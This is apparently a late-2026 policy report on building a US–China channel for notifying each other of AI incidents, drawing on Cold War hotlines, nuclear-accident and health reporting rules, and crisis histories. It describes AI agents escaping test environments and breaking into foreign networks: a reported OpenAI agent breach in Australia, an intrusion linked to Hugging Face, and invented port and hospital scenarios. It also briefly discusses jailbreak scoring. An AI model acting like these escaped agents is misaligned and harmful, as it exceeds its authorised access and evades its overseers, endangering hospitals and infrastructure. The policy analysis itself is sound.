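This method suited two enemies because its security depended on the tape and not on a secret design, so neither had to show the other how its best ciphers worked. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), a Norwegian company made the machines for both ends, and the Soviet Union bought its set from the United States. Each government produced the tapes for the messages it would send. The American tapes reached Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet tapes reached Washington through the American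 embassy in Moscow.

One-time tape does not protect integrity, however. An attacker who flips a digit during transmission flips the same digit in the decoded message, and one who can guess the wording can change a word without knowing the key. A channel built today would need an added code to detect such changes.

The first version went into service in August 1963, about two months after the agreement. In 1971 the two sides agreed to add two satellite circuits, which began working in 1978, according to the U.S. Department of State's account of the 1984 agreement to expand the hotline. The 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps and drawings and began working in 1986. The keys were now random data on floppy disks, and both ends used the same make and model of fax machine. Operators coordinated their work over a separate encrypted text line, with a printer to record what they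 wrote. The system has since moved to e-mail over a secure computer link.

An AI channel could follow the same order and start with short written messages. Governments could add a way to send large technical files later, instead of delaying the first warning until they had agreed on a complete system.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline is for heads of government, who don't have time to read routine notices. In the 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner helped create a second kind of channel. Their proposal, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe it, included exchanging information on actions that the other side could misinterpret and staying in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. AI poses a problem similar to nuclear terrorism, since someone who works for neither government could commit a dangerous act.

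The centres that opened in Washington and Moscow on 1 April 1988 had a narrower job. They sent the notifications that arms control agreements required, over satellite links separate from the hotline, and had no role in managing crises. The 1987 agreement on the centres, published by the U.S. Department of State, kept this work routine. The two governments agreed on the scope and format of each notice, treated messages as confidential unless they decided otherwise, and met at least once a year to discuss problems. Either side could also send extra messages "as a display of good will". A government had to give 12 months' notice to leave, so it could not formally withdraw at once during a quarrel, although it could stop sending messages.

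A useful message can contain just a few facts, as missile-launch notices show. Russian Life (2009) reports that under a May 1988 agreement, each country gave the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours in advance. A radar operator who later saw a missile rise could compare it with the notice.

The centres' most useful lesson is probably that a channel needs regular use. An AI channel that carried only emergencies might go unused for a year and fail at its first real message. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American and Soviet centres exchanged 1,800 messages in 1988 in support of two agreements, and by 1997 traffic had grown to 15,000 notifications, about 41 a day, in support of 20 agreements. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one includes other countries. The American centre has staff on duty around the clock, and the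 U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* states that its officers translate notices from five languages. Officers handling this traffic would notice a broken line or an ambiguous form within hours.

### Deadlines for nuclear accidents and epidemics

Accidents require different rules from planned launches, because the government may know little and have reasons to keep quiet. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that a release of radioactive material may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The duty applies even if a private company caused the accident, and it begins once a release across borders is likely. By 2020 the convention had 133 parties, including four international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency,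 2020).

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, separates the first warning from the details. The warning gives the nature, time and location of the accident. A fuller report follows promptly, with the facility involved, the known or suspected cause, the likely spread, the weather and the protective measures. Under Article 5, states have to provide this information only "as then available" and must update it, so a government can't justify silence by saying its investigation is incomplete. But nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of activities, so reporting an accident with one is voluntary. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI.

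"Forthwith" is open to dispute, so the health rules set deadlines in hours instead. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. WHO's *Reporting events* adds that countries should assess each event within 48 hours, using a fixed set of questions. A country could therefore meet both deadlines and still report three days after its officials learned of an outbreak, and neither deadline starts until someone has detected it.

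Under the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), WHO can follow up reports from sources other than the government concerned, which must acknowledge the request and give what information it has within 24 hours. Governments using an AI channel need a similar right to ask, because the victim of an attack may detect it before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI linked its agents to it. If the victim had been in China, Beijing could have sent Washington the attackers' network addresses and asked whether any American developer recognised them.

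The volume of reports also shows that the threshold for reporting should be low. According to WHO (2023), 4,861 acute health events were reported between 2007 and 2022, and seven of them, about one in 700, became global emergencies. WHO scans 60,000 pieces of information in an average month and identifies 35 new events. If governments were punished for reporting events that did not become emergencies, they would soon stop reporting serious ones too.

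Confidentiality makes reporting easier, since a country may fear losing trade and tourists. WHO generally keeps a notification from other countries until certain conditions apply, such as the disease having spread across borders, so those countries may learn of a danger late. The 2024 amendments moved the balance slightly toward disclosure. If a country refuses WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows, where the earlier text used "may" (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States*, 2024). AI companies will want similar protection for their secrets and share prices, and governments will need to agree in advance when that protection ends.

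### The 2026 recommendations

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on nuclear, cyber and health precedents for their provisional design of a US–China channel. They find four gaps in existing lines. The first is speed, because the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice of a call. The second is expertise, because the people who answer may not be able to judge what an AI incident means. The third is shared definitions and procedures for AI incidents, which the two governments do not have. The fourth is resilience, because existing lines have suffered whenever relations were bad. A resilient channel would survive political quarrels as well as technical failures.

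They would therefore keep the channel voluntary, limit it to technical facts and use it regularly outside emergencies. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop during a dispute. In one version, the US State Department would lead, with technical support from CAISI, while China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main AI regulator. This arrangement copies the American nuclear centre, where a diplomat is director and a senior military officer is deputy.

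Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident may be too narrow. It covers a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The July breach exposed credentials and private code but did not require a national emergency response, so it might not qualify, even though a foreign government would have wanted this kind of early warning. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, one of which could cover near misses, much as the nuclear centres accept messages of goodwill.

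They would also use a different channel for attacks that clearly come from a state. This is sensible after an investigation, but in the first hours nobody may know whether a state is responsible. The two governments should be able to send a first notice before they have decided.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published in September 2026, makes the notification procedure part of a standing forum that would also develop shared definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. The forum is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence communication lines for military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Those lines would need a much faster procedure than a call booked two days ahead.

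### CATALINK

A cyber-attack large enough to need a warning could also disable the internet and telephone networks. Since 2019, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has been developing CATALINK, a back-up line for nuclear crises that would supplement existing hotlines.

The design dates from the report *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security. Each leader would have a "Puck", a small computer that does little except encrypt and decrypt short text messages. Anyone could inspect its hardware and software, and each country could have the processor made at a factory it trusts. Its core would be an operating system whose developers have proved mathematically that it works as specified. Users would exchange keys in person before a crisis. They could choose their own ciphers, but the ciphers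 would have to detect altered messages, which one-time tape could not do.

A separate network called ROCCS would carry the messages. It is a mesh, in which each relay passes data to its neighbours and traffic takes another path if one relay fails. The relays could use satellites, fibre-optic cables, radio or ships at sea. They would run all the time, partly because equipment stored for emergencies often fails and partly because constant encrypted traffic hides when leaders are talking. The sender would get a receipt only after the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message.

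Writing, sending and reading a message would take about ten minutes if both operators were ready. Messages that the two sides had agreed on and translated in advance would take much less time. These speeds are fast enough for most AI incidents, given how long the developer may take to report one.

CATALINK's simplicity would help protect it from AI agents that are good at finding software flaws, since a small program gives them less to attack. But it would suit only some of the communication governments need. At 300 bits per second, for instance, a one-megabyte list of compromised addresses would take more than seven hours to send. The system would also connect leaders and nuclear commanders, who are the wrong people to receive such a list.

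CATALINK was still a concept in May 2025, according to *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025). Experts at a workshop six months earlier had advised the institute developing it to seek comments from Russian and Chinese engineers, whose governments would have to trust the design. An AI channel could begin with ordinary encrypted equipment and add a system like CATALINK later as a back-up.

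### A sample notification

In this invented case, a private developer has lost control of AI agents during a test, and some have entered computers at foreign ports. The developer's government sends a notice less than an hour after hearing from the company, then corrects it six hours later.

| Field | First notice, 03:10 UTC | Update, 09:10 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agents left their test environment at about 22:00 yesterday. The developer told us at 02:15. | The agents left earlier, at 19:40. |
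| System | About 40 agents running an unreleased research model from a private company. | The number was 62. |
| Behaviour | They used stolen passwords to enter scheduling computers at two of your ports. Addresses attached. | They also entered a third port. We have no evidence that they changed any files. |
| Intent | No part of our government ordered this. We suspect an accident during a test. | No change. |
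| Containment | The developer stopped its agents at 01:50. Copies may be running elsewhere. | We found and stopped two copies on rented servers. The search continues. |
| Help sought | Please block the attached addresses and keep your logs. | Please send the logs from the third port. |
| Confidence | 95% that the agents came from this developer; 40% that all have stopped. | 99% and 75%. |

The first notice gives the wrong time and the wrong number of agents, but these errors do the recipient little harm, and it gains six hours to protect its ports. The recipient can use the separate confidence figures to judge which statements to rely on, and stating them as percentages avoids the risk that "likely" is translated as "certain". To save more time, the two sides could translate the field names and common phrases in advance. For the categories, Elmgren and Koh suggest building on existing work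 such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database.

The field on intent is the hardest to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same words. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects the other side to send a notice after 90% of accidents, and after 40% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. When a notice arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate becomes:

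(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%

If no notice arrives, it becomes:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

With these invented figures, the notice roughly halves the suspicion and silence more than doubles it. Yet the government may be silent only because its developer has not reported anything. If domestic reporting is weak, a channel could therefore make an accident look more like an attack, so each side should tell the other which incidents its companies have to report. Sending a brief "we are investigating" as soon as a question arrives also helps. The attached addresses are better evidence than any statement of intent because the recipient can compare them with its own logs.

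### Could an existing channel do the job?

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in 2024 and thought the United States and China could either build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. His model for the second, cheaper option was the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which gave the hotline an additional use. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans in September 2026 for an incident line on AI risk. The leaders' hotline would still be useful if an incident became a crisis, but it connects the wrong people for ordinary notices, and a call between presidents may make the matter seem more serious than it is.

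Computer emergency teams, which help organisations respond to cyber-attacks, are a stronger alternative. Many have staff on duty at all hours and are used to exchanging technical details with foreign colleagues. Chatham House says contacts between experts were important in the response to WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, because they could work outside ordinary diplomacy. These teams would handle the port incident in the sample well. They would know less about a model that had helped someone design a pathogen, and may lack the standing to assure another government that an attack was unintended.

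AI safety institutes, by contrast, understand the models and know the developers, but they mainly do research and testing. Chatham House wants to give them formal roles in crisis response and considers their international network the best place to base rapid-response teams, starting among allies. China was not a founding member of that network, so this would not connect the two countries that have the leading developers. The institutes could instead advise each national contact point, while computer emergency teams exchanged the technical files and diplomats handled questions of intent.

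Other countries will want to join, since an escaped agent can enter any network connected to the internet, as one did in Australia. Linking every pair of countries directly would take 45 connections for ten countries and 18,528 for all 193 UN members. A central office would need only one connection to each country, but it would be an attractive target for spies, and some governments might not trust its staff. Encrypting messages so that the office could forward but not read them would reduce both problems, but its staff could not then help interpret them.

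Elmgren and Koh prefer to begin with two countries because a larger group brings more competing agendas. Chatham House expects multilateral talks to be too slow in an emergency. That objection applies more to joint decisions than to warnings, since the IAEA can pass on a notice of a nuclear accident without asking its members to vote. The 1986 convention lets a state warn its neighbours directly or through the agency. If Washington and Beijing used the same notification form as other governments, they could begin with a direct line between themselves and send the same notice to any country whose networks were at risk.

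## Would the US–China incident channel work in a crisis?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents, but by early December 2026 neither government had announced that it was working. Its value in a crisis depends on whether officials would learn of an incident in time to use the line, and whether they would send and answer messages.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

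American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because both sides had sent diplomats and security generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. The change of president alone may explain it, but a forum run by technical agencies would probably have been harder to abandon.

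AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the US government issued no matching statement. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. US officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

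The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits and for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

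The clearest difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference could matter once officials write definitions, because the US government uses SI for AI in general, while most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. By the researchers' definition, an "SI incident" has never happened.

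The leaders also disagreed about what the talks were for. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he still expected the channel to be set up. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the two sides had already agreed to establish it. By either account, the channel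 did not yet exist more than six weeks after the September summit.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The newspaper's account does not mention the channel. The White House had not published an account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared, so the American version comes mostly from interviews.

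Trump told NBC in one of these interviews that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for SI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement between the leaders, but Trump also said they had not discussed a definition. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails, and Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of SI. The phrase is best read as Trump's description of a conversation, not something China accepted.

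Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems. Volný also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

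| Meeting | Account from Washington | Account from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No statement on an AI dialogue at the time | A new AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI dialogue, with the next exchange "by November"; a channel for SI incidents | AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November"; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interviews: "minimum guardrails", humans involved in military decisions | Coordination against AI risks, AI under human control |

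It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised November exchange. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be a natural occasion to announce that the channel is open.

### What the two governments have not published

Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the notices would contain. Neither government appears to have clarified this since, and neither has named the offices at each end or given a start date.

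The channel's purpose would depend on which incidents trigger its use. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported under Triolo's trigger if the victim were Chinese, but probably not under Chan's. With Chan's trigger, the channel might go unused for years.

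Some relevant incidents may not involve a break-in. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in the spring of 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, because AI had produced a false intelligence report. In a case like that, the endangered government needs to ask the other government a question, and the other government may not know that anything is wrong.

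Whether the channel works in a crisis also depends on which offices run it. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, but Asia Society warns that the Treasury has a small staff and doesn't usually have a major role in AI policy. The State Department's arms control bureau has more experience preventing escalation. China's foreign ministry conducts international talks on AI but can't give orders to the country's security services or regulators.

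The governments may have agreed on more than they have announced. They have good reason to keep phone numbers and encryption arrangements secret. But they can't keep the triggers entirely secret, because companies need to know what to report.

The agreement doesn't require either government to use the channel, and nobody would check whether a government had held back a warning. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. This is one reason not to dismiss a modest channel, since a more demanding one might not exist.

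### Would China answer?

The United States and China already have several lines for emergencies. The presidents have had a secure telephone link since 1998, and the two defence ministries agreed on theirs in 2008. A hotline on cybercrime followed in 2016. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace what happened when American officials tried to reach China during crises:

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
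|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged US radio messages, then ignored them |
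| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused Austin's call |

The balloon case is the most discouraging. US officials believed the two countries had set up the defence line for just such an event. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

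Freeman and McFarland give several explanations. Chinese leaders suspect that a reliable hotline makes the United States bolder, much as a driver who feels safe in a seatbelt may speed. Some Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and strengthen China's negotiating position. A government that stays silent keeps its rival worrying about what it will do next, and it would lose some of that pressure by answering at once.

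Their other explanation is that the Chinese system, rather than any strategy, would delay a reply even when China wanted to give one. Information flows mainly downwards, and an official who talks to a foreign government without permission risks a charge of foreign influence. Nobody wants to respond until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days.

These cases don't show that China would ignore a warning about AI. All were military or diplomatic confrontations, and in most, China considered itself the injured party. In the one success, China feared an attack and wanted to hear that none was coming. If an unknown program were attacking Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials would have a similar reason to read an American message.

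It is harder to predict whether China would send a warning. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent in American networks, warning the US would mean admitting the failure to a rival that could respond with sanctions. The Chinese government might prefer to fix the problem quietly and hope that nobody traced it. Washington would be tempted to withhold a warning too, because it might reveal what an unreleased American model can do.

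Written messages could help with the delay. Freeman and McFarland take up a suggestion by Christian Ruhl that the line should let an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without saying anything a superior might later regret, though Washington still wouldn't know what China intended.

### What the maritime talks suggest

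The two militaries' talks on safety at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, are a more hopeful precedent. Godek and Elmgren modelled their proposed forum on these talks and argue that such talks can last if they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and give both sides something useful.

American and Chinese officers met most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the two presidents were in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that ship and aircraft operators discussed how to avoid unsafe encounters. A separate working group on crisis communications had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. China objected to the new chip rule but didn't cancel the maritime meeting two days later, so technical talks can survive at least some disputes.

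The maritime talks have not continued through every dispute. China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and the working group did not meet again until 2024. The agreement was already three years old when the two aircraft collided in 2001, yet the American ambassador still had to wait 12 hours. The maritime record is fairly good evidence that a dialogue can continue in quiet times and restart after a quarrel, but it offers little support for relying on one in the middle of a crisis.

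Godek and Elmgren call their proposed forum the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and each government would appoint a representative to lead its side. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity staff and people from industry. They would cover both civilian and military AI. The two governments would set up the forum in phases.

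The forum's reviews of past incidents may be the part of the channel most likely to work. Freeman and McFarland found that China often suspends contact during a crisis and returns to negotiate afterwards. Even if nobody answered the line when an incident happened, a forum that met a month later could still establish what happened and warn both countries' developers about the flaw. In a fast attack, the warning would come too late for the first victims but might protect later ones.

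Regular notices would also make silence easier to interpret. If a government normally reported two or three minor incidents a month and suddenly stopped, the other government would have reason to ask why. This works only if both sides report often enough to establish a pattern, which is an argument for Triolo's lower threshold.

A forum with permanent staff might also have survived the change of president that ended the Geneva talks. Freeman and McFarland propose a non-political coordinator attached to the US National Security Council, who would keep the same Chinese contacts from one administration to the next. They also recommend unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars. Participants in such meetings passed on China's fears in 2020, which helped Milley understand that he needed to call.

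### Would either government know in time?

The breach of Australia's health statistics portal shows how long a company can take to discover what its agents have done. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the portal, which is connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

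If OpenAI made the discovery on 1 August, it went 44 days without knowing and then took another 40 to inform Australia. If it made the discovery on 31 August, the figures are 74 and 10. In either case, most of the delay came before the discovery. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by 9 to 39 days.

Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could contact its government directly. Contacting the Chinese government would be much more awkward, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China and its lawyers would probably want the US government's approval before sending Chinese officials details of a security failure. The delay in a similar Chinese case may therefore be longer than the Australian delay.

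No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that bills to require such reports have stalled in Congress. The White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is developing ways for companies to report breaches and other incidents, but it is a task force with no regulatory powers.

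Some states have filled part of the gap. California requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office would still have to alert Washington. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that exposes files might not qualify. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

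**China.** The Chinese government can demand information from companies more easily. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network, so the government would probably hear quickly from a Chinese hospital under attack. It might not hear from a Chinese AI company whose agent had attacked a hospital abroad.

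Developers publish the weights of many Chinese models, which creates a further problem. Lee and Hedlin note that developers have much less insight into how people use a model once its weights are public. If someone in a third country downloads one and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer will have no logs of the attack. China could then truthfully answer that it knew nothing, but American officials might not believe it.

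### Who would assess the report?

Once a report arrives, someone in government has to decide whether it is serious and whether another country needs to know. According to Asia Society, the people who understand frontier models in the US and China have little authority, and the agencies with authority lack the expertise.

CAISI relies on companies' consent to test their models. Its name seems to have changed along with the government's vocabulary, since Delo calls it CAISSI and translates the new name as a centre for superintelligence standards and innovation. Its annual budget is $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite. CAISI's whole budget would come to about $250,000 for each American model.

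Politics has also interfered with the centre's work. Asia Society recounts that in April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. Under such pressure, the centre could still explain a developer's logs to the State Department, but it would struggle to insist that Washington warn Beijing.

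Other American agencies have more money and access to secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) understands cyber-attacks, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models on classified systems since 2024. But the NSA also spies on China, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt any message it helped write.

China has no single agency for frontier AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the science ministry each supervise part of the field. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is a network of research organisations that does not itself test models, though some of its members do. Many of the best experts work in institutes that can't order a company to hand over its internal logs.

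China's government can still act quickly when its leaders take an interest. It has sent officials from the CAC and the planning commission to AI companies to discuss holding back their most advanced models. Cai Qi, a senior Communist Party leader, oversees the cyberspace system, so Asia Society expects its warnings to reach the top quickly. Getting an answer from the top back to the foreign ministry may be harder, and its diplomats would have to explain a technical failure they had no power to investigate.

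Lee and Hedlin want the US government to make its rules for testing models public and binding. They also want an industry association or government agency, rather than the audited company, to choose and pay the outside auditors. For China, they suggest that the CAC set reporting requirements while technical bodies develop the tests. None of this requires an agreement between the two countries, so each could start before the channel opens.

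### A hospital network goes down

Suppose the computers of a large hospital in Chengdu stop working at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, which is 1 p.m. on Friday in Washington. An American company's AI agent has left its test environment, entered the hospital's network through rented servers in a third country, and disabled it while trying to finish a task. Neither government ordered the attack, and the agent is still trying to enter other hospitals' networks.

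| What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|
| 1. The hospital recognises an attack and reports it | Staff think the equipment has failed, or that ordinary criminals want a ransom |
| 2. Chinese investigators trace the traffic | The rented servers hide its origin, or investigators suspect American spies |
| 3. China asks Washington whether a US developer recognises the addresses | Officials wait for their leaders, who may prefer to accuse the United States in public |
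| 4. The American company notices that its agent has escaped | Nobody reads the logs for several weeks |
| 5. The company tells the US government | No federal law requires a report, and lawyers advise waiting for more facts |
| 6. US officials confirm the link and rule out a government operation | Agencies disagree about who decides, and intelligence agencies won't discuss their own work |
| 7. Washington sends a notice | The incident falls below the agreed threshold, or the White House wants to approve every word |
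| 8. Chinese officials give the addresses to other hospitals | The office that received the notice has no authority over the people who need it |

The US government could learn that an American agent may be responsible from either the Chinese question (steps 1 to 3) or the company's report (steps 4 and 5). Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding on the first day, independently of the others. The company's report alone would reach the government in 64% of cases, and at least one of the two routes would succeed in about 82%. The three remaining steps must also succeed, so a useful notice would reach the other hospitals that day in only about 42% of cases.

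With these invented figures, making any one of the last three steps certain would raise the result to 53%, while making the company's report to its government certain would raise it to only 46%, because the last three steps have no alternative route. The 80% chance that a company notices an escaped agent within a day is generous, given that OpenAI took weeks in the Australian case. If the real figure were 20%, the government would learn of the escape by one of the two routes in about 59% of cases, and most of those would depend on China asking.

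The sixth step may be the slowest. Before officials can write that nobody in the US government ordered the attack, someone has to ask the agencies that conduct secret cyber operations. Those agencies may refuse to answer in writing, or may want to know why China is asking. The US government could avoid this delay by sending the addresses first and discussing intent in a later message.

If the roles were reversed and a Chinese AI agent disabled a hospital in Ohio, American investigators would probably ask through the channel early, because they would face heavy public pressure to find the culprit. The history of the other hotlines suggests the reply could take days. A company with its own logs could at least tell the Chinese government what had gone wrong. If the attackers had used a downloaded Chinese model instead, China might have nothing to report, and the channel could carry little more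 than a denial.

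## What can governments share about frontier models, and what do they hold back?

A warning about an escaped agent can fit into a few lines. Assessing how dangerous a model is before anything goes wrong requires much more information, most of which belongs to a company with commercial reasons to keep it secret. Some of it would also help an attacker. What a government can safely share therefore depends on the type of information and who receives it.

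### Five levels of sharing

The levels in this table run roughly from the least to the most sensitive.

| Level | Benefit to the receiver | Danger if it leaks or helps a rival | Main route today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Can run the same test and compare scores | Developers can train their models on the tasks | Publication, the institutes' network, standards bodies |
| Test results | Learns what a model can do without testing it | Criminals learn which model to misuse or steal, and a rival learns how far behind it is | Public summaries, with fuller reports to close allies |
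| Incident and vulnerability reports | Can block an attack or repair a flaw | Attackers use the flaw before anyone repairs it | Computer emergency teams and, once it opens, the US–China channel |
| Details of safeguards and their weaknesses | Can check a model's protections and look for the same weakness elsewhere | Anyone can copy a working method of getting round them | From developers to the British and American institutes, by agreement |
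| Access to models or weights | Can run its own tests and find flaws in its own networks | A user can attack with the model, and a thief can keep the weights for good | Supervised access by voluntary agreement; the weights of closed models normally stay with the developer |

The order is only rough, because each level contains both harmless and dangerous details. An institute can publish how many attempts it allows at each task and keep the tasks secret. A test result can be a single score, but it can also include the logs of a successful attack, which others could follow as instructions.

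Even test methods can be politically sensitive when they include a pass mark, because the mark reflects how much risk a government will accept. Fort therefore thought safety thresholds suited like-minded countries, while the United States and China might start with standards for incident response and recovery.

What is safe to share also changes over time. A report of a software flaw is dangerous until users have installed the fix, and mostly harmless afterwards. A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, works until the developer blocks it and may be only a paragraph long.

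Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that would let people discuss a jailbreak without sharing it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. An institute could send an ally these four scores without the prompt.

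Nobody has settled how much access to models is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. It also reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An institute without the power to fine developers may therefore get more access than a regulator, as long as developers remain willing to provide it.

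### Who may pass on a secret?

Governments protect their own information by classifying it. American officials mark a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its disclosure could damage national security. A reader needs a security clearance and a reason to see it. Officials can add a marking that excludes all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries.

If American agencies run their classified cyber benchmark on a model, they will probably have to classify the detailed results too. RUSI objects that the US government also classifies the threshold it uses to decide which models it wants to see first. As a result, an ally can't tell whether a model its hospitals are about to use exceeds that threshold.

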